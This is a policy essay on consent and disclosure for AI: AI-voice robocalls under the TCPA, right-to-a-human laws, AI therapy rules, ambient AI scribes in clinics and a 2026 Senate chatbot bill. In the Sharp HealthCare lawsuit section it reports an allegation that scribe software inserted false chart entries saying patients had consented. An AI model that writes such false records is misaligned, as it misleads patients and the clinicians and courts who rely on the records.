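Customers who are less likely to buy after learning that a caller is an AI may be making an informed choice or acting on a prejudice against machines. Luo and colleagues favored the second explanation because the chatbot was objectively competent. But they measured competence by its ability to sell, and a chatbot that sells as well as a skilled salesperson doesn't necessarily leave its customers better off.

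Suppose one customer declines to talk to an AI because they don't want to make financial decisions with a machine. They acted on a fact they care about, and a sale without disclosure would have depended on hiding it. Another customer declines because they wrongly assume the AI doesn't understand the product, and misses an offer they would have been happy with. Each counts as one lost sale. The harm a consent rule does to customers depends on how many are like the second one. A supporter of consent could still argue that people are entitled to refuse for bad reasons, just as ESIGN lets them keep paper out of habit.

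One way to tell whether disclosure reduces sales through informed choice or prejudice is to track how many buyers later cancel. Suppose 100 people buy from an undisclosed AI and 70 of them later cancel, while 20 buy from a disclosed one and 2 cancel. Disclosure would have prevented 68 purchases that people regretted and 12 that they would have kept, which would point to informed choice. If instead 5 of the 100 and 1 of the 20 had cancelled, disclosure would have prevented 4 regretted purchases and 76 that people would have kept, which would point to prejudice.

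Researchers could also include the AI's record in the disclosure for some customers, such as how often its answers about the product are correct. If sales recovered, mistaken beliefs about the AI's competence probably caused the drop; otherwise, customers may simply have wanted to deal with a person. Luo and colleagues found a smaller drop among customers who had experience with AI, which suggests that mistaken beliefs explain at least part of it, although those customers may have already liked AI more.

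Gallegos and colleagues instead changed the label while keeping the message the same. This separates the response to the label from any difference in quality, but it can't show whether that response is unreasonable, because some people value human contact for its own sake. To measure how much they value it, a company could offer each customer a choice between an AI now and a person after a wait, and vary the wait at random from zero to 20 minutes. The zero-minute group would show what people prefer when both options are equally convenient, which Jabarian and Henkel's experiment could not. The other groups would show how many customers would wait to talk to a person.

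## AI on the telephone and in customer service

US telephone law already has something close to an opt-in rule for AI. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a 1991 federal law against unwanted automated calls, a company generally needs a person's consent before calling them with an artificial voice. The TCPA doesn't apply when the consumer calls the company, but several newer laws let callers ask for a human.

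### What a caller needs before the phone rings

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) prohibits calls made with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the caller has "the prior express consent of the called party". It exempts emergency calls, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the detailed rules, can add other exemptions. Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for at least $500, and a court can triple that amount if the caller broke the law knowingly.

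Congress didn't define prior express consent. Since 2012 the FCC has required stricter consent for sales calls than for other calls, as the federal appeals court in Atlanta explained in *Insurance Marketing Coalition Limited v. Federal Communications Commission* (Eleventh Circuit, 2025). The FCC accepts consent in any form, including speech, for informational calls such as fraud alerts and school closing notices. It requires a signed agreement for calls that advertise or sell something, though the signature can be electronic. The agreement must authorize the seller to deliver advertising by automated call, list the phone number, and disclose clearly and conspicuously what the person is agreeing to.

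Suppose a garage wants to use an AI voice to call its customers. It can call a customer to say their car is ready if they gave their number and said to call. To call the same customer to sell them new tires, it needs a signed agreement.

That agreement must also tell customers that they don't have to sign it to buy anything. Telephone law is a better model for AI on this point than ESIGN, which has no equivalent rule and so lets a bank turn away a customer who won't accept electronic records.

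### Bringing AI voices under the old rule

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. On February 8, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) explains that companies may still use AI voices if they follow the rules for other artificial or prerecorded voices. The headline of the FCC's press release (2024), which said the agency was making AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, was therefore an exaggeration.

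The ruling also said the TCPA applies even when a live agent controls the AI voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). This closed a possible loophole, in which a company could have had an employee operate the voice and then argued that a person was making the call.

But the ruling didn't require anyone to mention AI. Someone who agreed in 2020 to calls with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" probably expected a recording. Under the ruling, that consent also covers a machine that can answer questions and argue back. The FCC's rules require calls with an artificial voice to identify the business responsible, but not to disclose that the voice is artificial.

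The FCC proposed to fill both gaps in August 2024. Its *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (FCC, 2024) would have required callers to say, when asking for consent, that it may include AI-generated calls. A written agreement for sales calls would have had to authorize AI content specifically. Callers would also have had to state clearly at the start of each call that it used AI.

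This rule was weaker than requiring separate consent to AI, because one signature could still have covered both recordings and AI. The FCC asked the public whether to require separate consent instead. It also asked whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting other automated ones, and whether a special tone should mark an AI call. One of its concerns was that people who thought they had refused AI calls would be confused to get one anyway.

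The FCC also asked whether companies should be allowed to keep using consent they had already collected, either for a limited time or indefinitely. Large businesses rely on that consent for a great many calls every day. An indefinite exemption would have left the person who signed up in 2020 with only the notice at the start of the call.

The FCC took comments until October 25, 2024, but appears not to have issued a final rule. Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling* reports that in October 2025 the commissioners unanimously proposed to simplify or eliminate several TCPA rules on callers that they considered outdated, and asked for comments on changing how people withdraw consent.

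### How a web form becomes consent

Companies often get consent to sales calls through someone else's website, long before they call. The Eleventh Circuit's opinion describes the usual arrangement. A person looking for cheap car insurance visits a comparison site, enters their details and agrees to hear from the site's "partners". The site then sells those details, called a lead, to companies that offer what the person wants. Other firms buy leads from many sites and resell them. The eventual call may come from a business the person has never heard of.

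The list of partners can be very long. In 2022 the FCC acted against Urth Access over robocalls about student loans. The consent for the calls came from websites about unrelated subjects, which listed more than 5,000 potential callers on a separate page.

Sometimes the person never visited the site. *Challenging Electronic Assent to Arbitration, Robocalls, and More*, a National Consumer Law Center guide for lawyers who represent consumers, explains that marketers who earn a fee for each lead have a reason to invent leads with bots or "click farms" of people paid to fill in forms. Middlemen may also alter a lead so that it seems to come from a different website. Lawyers can sometimes spot fake leads when hundreds of entries share one internet address or when name fields contain asterisks and brackets.

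A company that is sued may produce what looks like a video of the consumer filling in the form. According to NCLC, this is a reenactment and doesn't show who was at the keyboard. If the consumer denies having agreed, the company has to prove that the consumer was the one who clicked. That can be difficult because the company usually doesn't own the website and may have bought the lead through several intermediaries.

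The guide dates from about 2021 and takes the consumer's side, and lawsuits tend to involve the worst cases, so we can't use it to estimate what share of recorded consents are false. But fake consent is evidently more than an occasional problem, because enough businesses have lost money buying fake leads to support an industry of fraud detection firms.

Even a real click may not show consent. In *Kauders v. Uber* (2021), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a rider who pressed a button labeled "done" had not accepted Uber's terms. The registration screen emphasized the payment details and made the terms easy to miss. The dispute was about arbitration, but a website could hide consent to robocalls in the same way.

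NCLC argues that ESIGN should prevent some of this. The FCC requires a written disclosure before someone agrees to sales robocalls, so a website that gives the disclosure electronically should first take the consumer through ESIGN's consent steps, including the demonstration that they can open electronic records. That follows from the text of section 101(c), although consumers would have to consent to receiving the disclosure electronically before they could consent to the calls. The FCC was less strict in 2012, when it said companies could obtain ESIGN-compliant consent through a website form, a keypress or a voice recording.

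### The courts reject extra conditions

In 2023 the FCC tried to stop websites from using a single click to authorize calls from thousands of companies. It adopted two new conditions for sales calls. People would have to consent to each seller separately, which became known as one-to-one consent. The calls would also have to be "logically and topically associated" with the website where the person agreed, so consent given while shopping for a car loan would not cover calls about debt consolidation.

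The Insurance Marketing Coalition, a trade group whose members include lead sellers, challenged both conditions. The Eleventh Circuit struck them down on January 24, 2025, shortly before they would have taken effect. It held that the TCPA uses the ordinary legal meaning of consent, under which a person only has to state "clearly and unmistakably" that they are willing to get the call. Someone can clearly agree to calls from Bank A and Bank B by ticking one box. The FCC's lawyers had conceded this, and the court said good policy could not make up for the FCC's lack of authority. The FCC formally dropped the change that July, according to Faegre Drinker's *FCC Ends Quest to Amend its Definition of "Prior Consent"* (2025).

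The reasoning creates a problem for AI-specific consent. If people can clearly agree to artificial voices in general, a court could see requiring them to agree to AI as well as another condition that Congress never imposed. The FCC could reasonably reply that someone who expected a recording hasn't clearly agreed to a conversation with a machine. Still, the agency might spend years defending its rule and lose, while Congress could settle the matter in a sentence. Requiring a notice at the start of each call would be safer because it wouldn't redefine consent, and the TCPA separately directs the FCC to set standards for what artificial-voice messages must announce.

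In June 2025, the Supreme Court weakened the FCC's position further in a case about unwanted faxes. SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* summarizes the 6–3 decision, written by Justice Kavanaugh. A trial court hearing a TCPA suit must now interpret the Act itself. It owes the FCC's interpretation "appropriate respect" but doesn't have to follow it. NCLC's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power* describes this as a fundamental change in how courts treat the agency's orders.

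Under *McLaughlin*, a trial court could reject the FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices, but that seems unlikely because a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. A court is more likely to reject the requirement of written consent for sales calls, since the TCPA's consent provision doesn't contain the word "written".

One appeals court has already rejected a written-consent requirement for automated calls. In the Fifth Circuit case *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX, Incorporated* (2026), Radley Bradford, a Texas homeowner, had put a cellphone number on a pest-control contract. The company made prerecorded calls to schedule "renewal inspections", and Bradford sued because it had never obtained written consent. The court held that spoken consent is enough for any automated call, including a sales call, and that Bradford had given it.

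The court defined express consent as direct and unequivocal, "requiring no inference or implication to supply its meaning". But its finding that Bradford had consented depended partly on inference. Bradford had given the number in case the company needed to get in touch, apparently with appointment reminders in mind. The court noted that Bradford hadn't limited the calls to that purpose, had never objected to them and had renewed the contract four times. This reasoning is closer to UETA's test, which is based on the parties' conduct, than to ESIGN's affirmative consent. By the same reasoning, a customer who writes a number on a plumber's contract may have agreed to sales calls from the plumber's AI.

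The decision binds federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Elsewhere the FCC's written-consent rule still applies unless a court has rejected it, as JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements* notes. Where courts follow the Fifth Circuit, its view also weakens NCLC's argument about ESIGN, because section 101(c) doesn't apply if the TCPA doesn't require the disclosure to be in writing.

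### The request to exempt political calls

The rule on AI voices could soon have a large exception. In August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial or prerecorded voices on cellphones without consent. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) reports that the proposal would limit the number of calls and let people opt out. If the FCC grants the request, an opt-out rule would replace the opt-in rule for political calls.

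ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports that David McIntosh, president of the Club for Growth, thinks talking to voters deserves at least as much constitutional protection as telling customers about their deliveries. He has a good point about consistency, since the FCC already lets companies make some calls about packages, bank accounts and medical appointments without consent. But those calls concern something the person has bought or arranged, while a voter may have no connection with the group that is calling. The Club for Growth also says the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and improve polling.

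Opponents expect more calls and more deception. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Writing for NCLC, Rouzer (2026) warned in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* of deepfakes that imitate recognizable voices.

Some state and federal laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that the exemption would open "a huge opportunity for abuse". The consent rule helps against deceptive calls because the authorities only have to show that the caller used an artificial voice without permission, not that the message was false or meant to mislead. In 2020, tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas received robocalls falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest.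 The FCC fined the two men behind the calls about $5.1 million under the TCPA.

The petition was still pending on October 20, two weeks before the midterm elections, according to The Dispute Index.

### When the consumer contacts the company

None of these rules helps someone who calls their bank and reaches an AI. The TCPA covers only calls that a company makes, and the FCC left incoming calls out of its 2024 proposal to avoid burdening customer service systems already in wide use. Lawmakers instead let the company answer with AI but require it to provide a person in some circumstances.

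| Rule | Who must provide a person | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Companies selling financial services at a distance through online tools | On request before the contract, and afterwards in "justified cases" | Applies since June 19, 2026 |
| US FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 | Airlines | At any hour, free of charge | In force |
| California's AB 578 | Food delivery platforms | When the automated system can't resolve the problem | In force since January 2026 |
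| Spain's customer service law | Large companies and providers of basic services | On request | Passed in December 2025, with a year for companies to adapt |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Businesses that handle customer service communications | On request | US Senate bill |
| FCC call center proposal | Communications providers using overseas call centers | On request | Proposed in March 2026 |

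The EU directive comes closest to addressing AI directly, since its preamble gives chatbots and automated financial advice as examples of online tools. Suppose someone in Germany asks a bank's chatbot about early withdrawals before opening a savings account. They can ask for a person before signing, and the bank must provide one who speaks the language of the contract information. If the chatbot can't explain a missing payment a year later, the customer has a right to a person only if the case is "justified", a word the directive doesn't define.

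This timing reflects the directive's purpose, to make sure people understand a financial product before they buy it. The timing is less useful for complaints, where people may have the most reason to want a human. The directive also gives way to EU laws on particular financial products that have their own rules about explanations, so a bank customer's right to a person can depend on whether they are asking about a savings account or a mortgage.

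Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally lets people demand human intervention when a company makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects entirely by automated means. A customer could use it to challenge an automated loan refusal, but not to avoid discussing the loan with a chatbot.

The US laws in force each apply to a single industry. The airline law entitles passengers to a live agent but lets carriers provide one by telephone, online chat or text message, so a stranded passenger may not be able to speak to the agent aloud. California's law makes customers try the automated system first. That keeps costs down, because software can handle simple refund requests, but it leaves the company well placed to decide when its own system has failed.

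The Keep Call Centers in America Act would apply much more widely. Senators Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, and Jim Justice, a West Virginia Republican, introduced it in July 2025, mainly to discourage companies from moving call center jobs abroad. Companies that did so could lose access to federal grants and loans. The bill would also require businesses to disclose at the start of a customer service conversation if they were using AI, and to transfer customers to a human in the United States on request. Most AI disclosure laws require notice but not a human alternative.

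The FCC's proposal covers the same jobs but was written with foreign workers in mind. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Limit Offshore Customer Service* (2026), providers would have to say at the start of a call if someone outside the country was handling it, and tell customers that they could move the call to a US-based agent. The FCC describes this option as "empowering consumers." The agency might also cap the share of calls that overseas centers can handle, perhaps at 30 percent.

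If a rule like this restricted overseas staff but not AI, a company that could no longer send most of its calls overseas might replace those workers with software instead of hiring Americans. Its customers would then have less chance of reaching a person than before. The Senate bill avoids this by covering both overseas staff and AI.

### Two different reasons to ask

For outgoing calls, consent protects people from an intrusion. People who refuse an AI sales call lose very little, at worst an offer they hadn't asked for. The law can therefore require consent in advance and treat silence as refusal. It doesn't need to guarantee a human alternative, because most people who refuse don't want a human salesperson either.

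If a customer seeking a refund or an explanation of a bill must choose between an AI and no help, a recorded yes means little. Asking for consent is worthwhile here only if customers who refuse can reach a person, much as existing customers who refuse electronic records under ESIGN normally continue to receive paper ones.

The right time to ask also depends on who places the call. When a company calls and asks for consent at the start of the conversation, it has already interrupted the person. But if it only gets consent earlier, on a website, whoever answers the phone may not know that the caller is an AI. The company therefore needs to get consent before an AI calls and disclose that it is an AI when someone answers. When the consumer calls, the company can do both at once by saying that an AI is available and asking whether the caller would like to use it or wait for a person.

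The human-alternative laws don't require affirmative consent. The AI goes ahead unless the customer objects, so in practice they are opt-out rules. Many people who would choose a human if asked probably won't request one. Consistent with this, few applicants assigned to the AI in Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment refused to continue. A company can discourage requests further by hiding the transfer option or making the wait unpleasant. A right to a human on request is worth little without a time limit. Spain's law sets one for telephone service generally, requiring companies to answer 95 percent of calls within three minutes on average.

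Asking every customer at the start for consent to talk to an AI would cost companies more, because some people who would have been satisfied with the AI would choose a person out of habit. Employees would spend time on simple questions while customers with harder problems waited longer. These problems are a better reason to let companies describe what the AI can do and how long the wait for a person is than to let them skip the question.

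Callbacks don't fit either situation exactly. Suppose a customer calls their bank about a suspicious payment, finds a long queue and leaves a number for someone to call back, and an hour later an AI voice calls. The bank almost certainly has the consent it needs under the TCPA, because the customer asked for the call and the bank isn't selling anything. But the customer expected a person, and the TCPA doesn't give them a right to speak to one.

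## Consent to AI in therapy and medical visits

Some patients already have to consent before a clinician uses AI during their visit. The AI usually listens and takes notes while the clinician and patient talk, so these patients aren't agreeing to talk to it. But clinics face the same problem of getting meaningful consent, and they have experience from millions of visits.

### What Illinois lets a therapy client agree to

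The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may not let AI do any of the following:

- make therapeutic decisions on its own;
- communicate directly with clients as part of their therapy, which includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress;
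- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the therapist hasn't reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The Act has no exception for consent, so a client who wants to talk to their therapist's chatbot between sessions can't authorize it by signing a form.

Therapists may use AI for office work such as scheduling and billing, and for "supplementary support" such as preparing session notes. They need the client's consent only if that support involves recording or transcribing a session, and they must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose. A therapist who takes notes by hand and later has AI tidy them up doesn't need consent under this provision, even though the software may receive the same private facts.

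The Act defines consent as "a clear, explicit affirmative act" that communicates a written agreement, which can be electronic. The agreement must be informed, voluntary and specific, and the client must be able to revoke it. An agreement doesn't count if the therapist obtains it through:

- the client's acceptance of general terms of use, or a similar document, that mixes descriptions of AI with unrelated information;
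- the client's hovering over, muting, pausing or closing a piece of digital content;
- deception.

Illinois law is a considerably better model for AI than ESIGN because it defines consent, which ESIGN does not. In Illinois, a paragraph about AI on page nine of a clinic's intake packet would not be enough to establish consent. Neither would closing a pop-up, which most American websites treat as accepting cookies.

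The Act requires agreement to be "freely given", which suggests that a therapist can't turn away a client who refuses consent, but it doesn't explicitly prohibit this. A California bill described by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) would require notice and consent before AI records or transcribes therapy, and would explicitly preserve all rights to care for patients who refuse.

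Violations of the Illinois Act can cost up to $10,000 each. But the Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its consent rule doesn't cover a psychiatrist who records sessions.

It may also miss the people who most need protection. A specialist interviewed for Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025) pointed out that people seek mental health support from general chatbots and companion apps, whose makers state in the fine print that these products don't offer therapy. Illinois exempts self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy, and companies may argue that their chatbots qualify. Five more states restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). These bans rely largely on the states' power to license mental health professionals, so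 they suit products sold as therapy better than companion apps.

### Notice without consent in California and Louisiana

California lets AI communicate with patients as long as the patients are told. Under the law reproduced in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030 (2024)*, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health must include a disclaimer and clear instructions for contacting a person. The disclaimer goes at the beginning of a letter or email, at the start and end of an audio message, and on the screen throughout a chat or video. Messages about appointments and bills don't need a disclaimer.

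Suppose a clinic's chatbot explains a blood test. The patient sees the disclaimer throughout and can look up how to reach a nurse. But AB 3030 doesn't require the patient to agree before the chatbot starts, and it sets no deadline for the nurse to respond.

The clinic can skip the disclaimer and the instructions if a licensed provider reads and reviews the message. This exemption makes sense if the concern is medical error, because a human has checked the text, but it doesn't help patients who want to know whether their doctor wrote to them. Illinois is stricter, since a therapist who takes full responsibility for AI-drafted notes still needs the client's consent to record the session.

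Louisiana's legislature considered requiring consent in 2026 but decided against it. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters* explains that the original bill would have required a patient's verbal consent before a clinician recorded a visit for AI transcription. If the patient declined, the clinician would have had to proceed without the AI. The Louisiana Legislature's *HB 475* (2026) shows that a House committee removed the consent requirement. The governor signed the bill on June 2, and since August 1, clinicians have only had to tell patients aloud before they start recording. Clinicians who don't may face discipline from their licensing board, but patients can't sue unless the clinician was grossly negligent or willfully broke the law.

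The law doesn't settle what happens when a patient objects. LAMMICO, a medical malpractice insurer, advises practices to decide for themselves how to respond, including whether to turn the tool off or end the visit. A patient who objects might therefore lose the appointment at some clinics but not others.

### How clinics ask

The tools at issue are often called ambient AI scribes. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* describes them as systems that listen to a consultation and draft notes for the clinician to review and approve.

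According to The HIPAA Journal, HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, doesn't require a patient's consent to the use of an AI scribe if the clinic has a suitable contract with the software company. Only a few states specifically require clinicians to disclose these tools, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. In much of the country, any duty to ask for consent therefore comes from laws on recording conversations, many of them much older than AI scribes.

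California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide For California Physicians* (2026) advises that consent must be explicit but can be spoken. Clinicians should explain the tool in plain language, ask any relatives in the room as well, and note the answer in the chart. They should stop recording immediately if someone withdraws consent.

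Consent practices vary even within San Diego. Sisson reports in *Does AI belong in the exam room?* that UC San Diego Health gets written consent once a year and asks everyone in the room again at each visit. Kaiser Permanente said its care teams ask patients and anyone accompanying them for permission. Scripps Health declined to discuss whether it uses an AI tool.

For *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (2025), Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues reviewed public documents from health care organizations and found that clinicians most commonly ask for consent aloud at the visit. Written forms were the second most common method. Software companies mostly leave the process to their customers, though some suggest wording. Abridge, which makes a widely used AI scribe, recommends that doctors describe "a tool that records our conversation" to help with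 the note, and then ask if that is okay.

This question is polite, and a patient can easily say no. But Abridge's script doesn't mention AI or that the recording will go to another company. An Illinois therapist who relied on this script would break the law.

Some clinics put up a sign instead. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 2.5 million uses of AI scribes at Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5 percent of patients refused when staff followed standard procedures such as a sign or a spoken explanation. Patients who walk past a sign haven't agreed to anything, and some won't have read it. The low refusal rate is good evidence that few patients objected, but not that the rest consented. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that Kaiser has since described a stricter policy to American Community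 Media, a news organization, saying that clinicians must get consent before using Abridge and that no one is recorded without consenting.

### Patients agree less often when they know more

Lawrence and colleagues also studied how patients and clinicians at NYU Langone Health, a large medical center in New York, experienced consent to an AI scribe. They observed and interviewed 18 clinicians who were trying the tool in 2024, and surveyed 103 patients who reported visits where an AI scribe was used.

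| What patients learned | Number who consented | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information about the tool | 84 of 103 | 81.6% |
| Details of its AI features, data storage and corporate involvement | 57 of 103 | 55.3% |

With the longer explanation, 27 fewer patients agreed, a drop of almost a third. The study was descriptive, not randomized, so the added detail may not account for the whole difference. The survey also asked about hypothetical situations, and refusing is easier in an app than in front of a doctor. Most of the patients had college degrees, and all spoke English. Still, many patients who agreed after a short script apparently would have refused if they had known more, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats that agreement as informed consent.

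The patients in the study wanted detailed disclosures. Between 96 and 98 percent rated it important to know how the clinic would use the audio, where it would go and who could access it, and 59 percent didn't want the software company to have their data. A critic could still object that a list of details makes an ordinary tool sound dangerous. Patients use plenty of medical software without hearing where it stores their data, and one doctor in the study found that asking permission could itself make people suspicious.

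Similarly, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that an AI label had practically no effect on persuasion, while showing people the chatbot's instructions roughly halved persuasion. People in both studies seemed to care less about whether AI was present than about what it was for and who controlled it. A consent prompt that mentions only AI may leave out the facts most likely to change someone's answer.

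Willingness also depended on the subject of the visit. Many patients said they would censor themselves with the scribe running:

- 35 percent when discussing mental health;
- 41 percent when discussing sexual health;
- 51 percent when discussing illegal activity.

They were more comfortable with AI writing routine notes (63 percent) than with AI helping to plan treatment (43 percent) or make a diagnosis (30 percent). Lawrence and colleagues therefore suggest letting patients agree to an AI scribe for some visits and not others. A single consent at registration would cover both a visit for a sprained ankle and a later conversation about depression.

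### Lawsuits over recorded visits

Patients have sued several health systems that use Abridge, alleging that no one asked them.

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in November 2025, after reading the notes from a July appointment. According to *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025), the complaint alleges that the clinic recorded the visit without telling him, and that Abridge automatically added false statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented". Saucedo's lawyers say the clinic apologized and acknowledged the recording when he complained. Sharp has declined to comment on the case, which was still open in April 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*.

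If the allegation about the charts is true, the software produced evidence of consent whether or not the patient had consented. The California Telehealth Resource Center suggests a standard chart entry that the patient "verbally consented/declined", which is useful only if a person picks the right word after hearing the answer. McCain and Abraham's looser reading of ESIGN's demonstration clause has a similar weakness, though it at least requires the customer to tick the box.

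The recording would be the best evidence of what the patient agreed to, but it may soon be deleted. Kaiser told American Community Media that it keeps recordings for no more than 14 days, and according to Saucedo's complaint, Sharp's vendor keeps them for about a month. Patients may not be able to get a copy even before then. According to the American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, a Washington State judge ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* that a patient had no right to the audio from an AI scribe, treating it as akin to a doctor's handwritten notes. Deleting audio quickly protects privacy, but it can leave a patient unable to disprove a false entry in the chart. A clinic could avoid this by asking for consent before it starts recording, having the patient repeat the answer once recording starts, and keeping that short clip with the note.

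The Sharp case also raises the question of whether spoken consent is enough. The California Telehealth Resource Center advises that it is, but Saucedo's lawyers argue that a separate California law on medical confidentiality requires written authorization before a clinic shares identifiable information with an outside company. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that this law even prescribes a font size for written authorizations. If Saucedo's lawyers are right, a California doctor could be breaking the law even when a patient sincerely answers yes to Abridge's suggested question.

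The potential damages are large enough to change how hospitals behave. In the lawsuit, Saucedo cites damages of $5,000 per violation and estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. One violation for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million.

Other lawsuits make related claims. Patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two more California health systems, in federal court in April 2026 (TechTarget). *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a lawsuit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. In Ohio, a parent whose two children received care at Dayton Children's Hospital alleges that no one mentioned the AI. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin) also reports an allegation that Abridge used the hospital's recordings to improve its products. The hospital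 strongly disputes the claims. Even a parent who had agreed to AI note-taking might not have expected the recordings to be used that way, which is a good argument for Illinois's requirement that the notice state a specific purpose.

Courts have decided little about consent itself. The Washington ruling concerned access to a recording. In January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois ruled for Heartland Dental and the phone company RingCentral in a case about AI transcription of patients' calls. Bloomberg Law's *Heartland Dental, RingCentral Beat AI Call-Transcription Suit* (2026) reports that the companies won under an exception in federal wiretapping law for communications services acting in the ordinary course of business. That exception doesn't depend on whether the patients agreed.

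### Saying no to a doctor

Despite these disputes, consent is easier to arrange in a clinic than on a website or a helpline, mainly because a refusal disrupts little. If the patient says no, the doctor turns off the scribe, continues the visit, and types the note. A bank whose customer refuses to talk to its chatbot has to find an employee to take over.

Clinicians also have long experience of asking for consent. For most medical care, they must already obtain informed consent by explaining what they propose, making sure the patient understands and letting the patient decide freely. Patients can ask a doctor questions, which they can't do with a cookie banner.

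But the doctor may not know the answers. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study based on observation and interviews, many physicians struggled to address patients' concerns about where the data went and who could see it. Several of the New York clinicians were also unsure how the company stored recordings.

They were also short of time. One complained that explaining the tool and getting consent is a waste when "you are counting every second of a visit." AI scribes are supposed to save doctors time, and a careful conversation about consent uses up some of the time saved.

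Patients' deference to their doctors is harder to fix. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" another clinician asked. Patients may agree because they trust the doctor, which is a good reason, or because they don't want to seem difficult before an examination, and the doctor can't tell which from their answer. Deference may partly explain why fewer than 0.5 percent refused at Kaiser, while more than 18 percent of the New York patients withheld consent in an anonymous survey even after the short explanation.

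Some doctors avoid the awkwardness by not asking certain patients. Clinicians in New York described using a "gut feeling" to identify patients who wouldn't like the tool and leaving it off for them. This protects patients who would have felt pressured into agreeing, but it also means that refusal rates leave out some of the people most likely to refuse.

A junior doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* pointed out that some hospital patients lack the capacity to consent, for example because of dementia or delirium. Under a strict opt-in rule, the AI scribe would have to stay off unless someone with legal authority consented for them. Illinois lets a legally authorized representative give this consent for a therapy client.

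Patients can also change their minds during a visit. *Impact of Ambient Scribes* describes patients asking doctors to switch the tool off or hesitating before disclosing something sensitive, and recommends a visible pause control and a clear sign that the tool is recording. Stopping the recording doesn't erase what the software has already captured, so a patient who objects after mentioning an affair also needs the right to have it deleted.

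One patient in New York suggested having the front desk ask, so that people wouldn't feel pressured into saying yes. Lawrence and colleagues recommend keeping this consent separate from general treatment forms and asking in two steps, with details sent before the visit and a short confirmation in the room. Sending the details early gives patients time to think without the doctor watching, and it takes up less of the appointment. But one clinician warned that people sometimes agree to forms before an appointment without reading them, so the conversation in the room would still have to cover the facts most likely to change a patient's mind.

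## A 2026 Senate bill on consent in chatbots

The Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026, a US Senate bill, defines affirmative consent more precisely than ESIGN does. But companies would need that consent only to use people's conversations in certain ways, such as training AI models. Before the AI starts talking, they would only have to give notice.

Senators Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Jim Justice, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on July 23. Despite its title, the bill protects users of every age. It refers to older people mainly in a ban on designs that exploit memory loss or isolation, and in plans for voluntary federal guidelines.

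### The definition beside ESIGN's

The bill defines affirmative consent as a "clear affirmative act" that gives "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous authorization" for a particular practice. The GDPR uses the same four adjectives to define consent.

| Element | ESIGN, section 101(c) | Senior Chatbot Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of consent | The consumer has "affirmatively consented", with no definition | A clear act that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous |
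| Silence | Excluded only by the word "affirmatively" | Inaction and continued use expressly don't count |
| The request | A clear and conspicuous statement | A clear and conspicuous disclosure that stands alone |
| What the company explains | Any paper option, withdrawal, scope, fees and equipment | The practice it wants consent for, in easy language |
| Refusing | No rule on how easy it must be | At least as prominent as agreeing, in no more steps |
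| Demonstration | Consent must reasonably demonstrate access | None |
| Withdrawal | A right to withdraw, with consequences disclosed in advance | No procedure, though users can delete their conversation history |
| Later changes | Fresh consent if the consumer might lose access | No separate rule |

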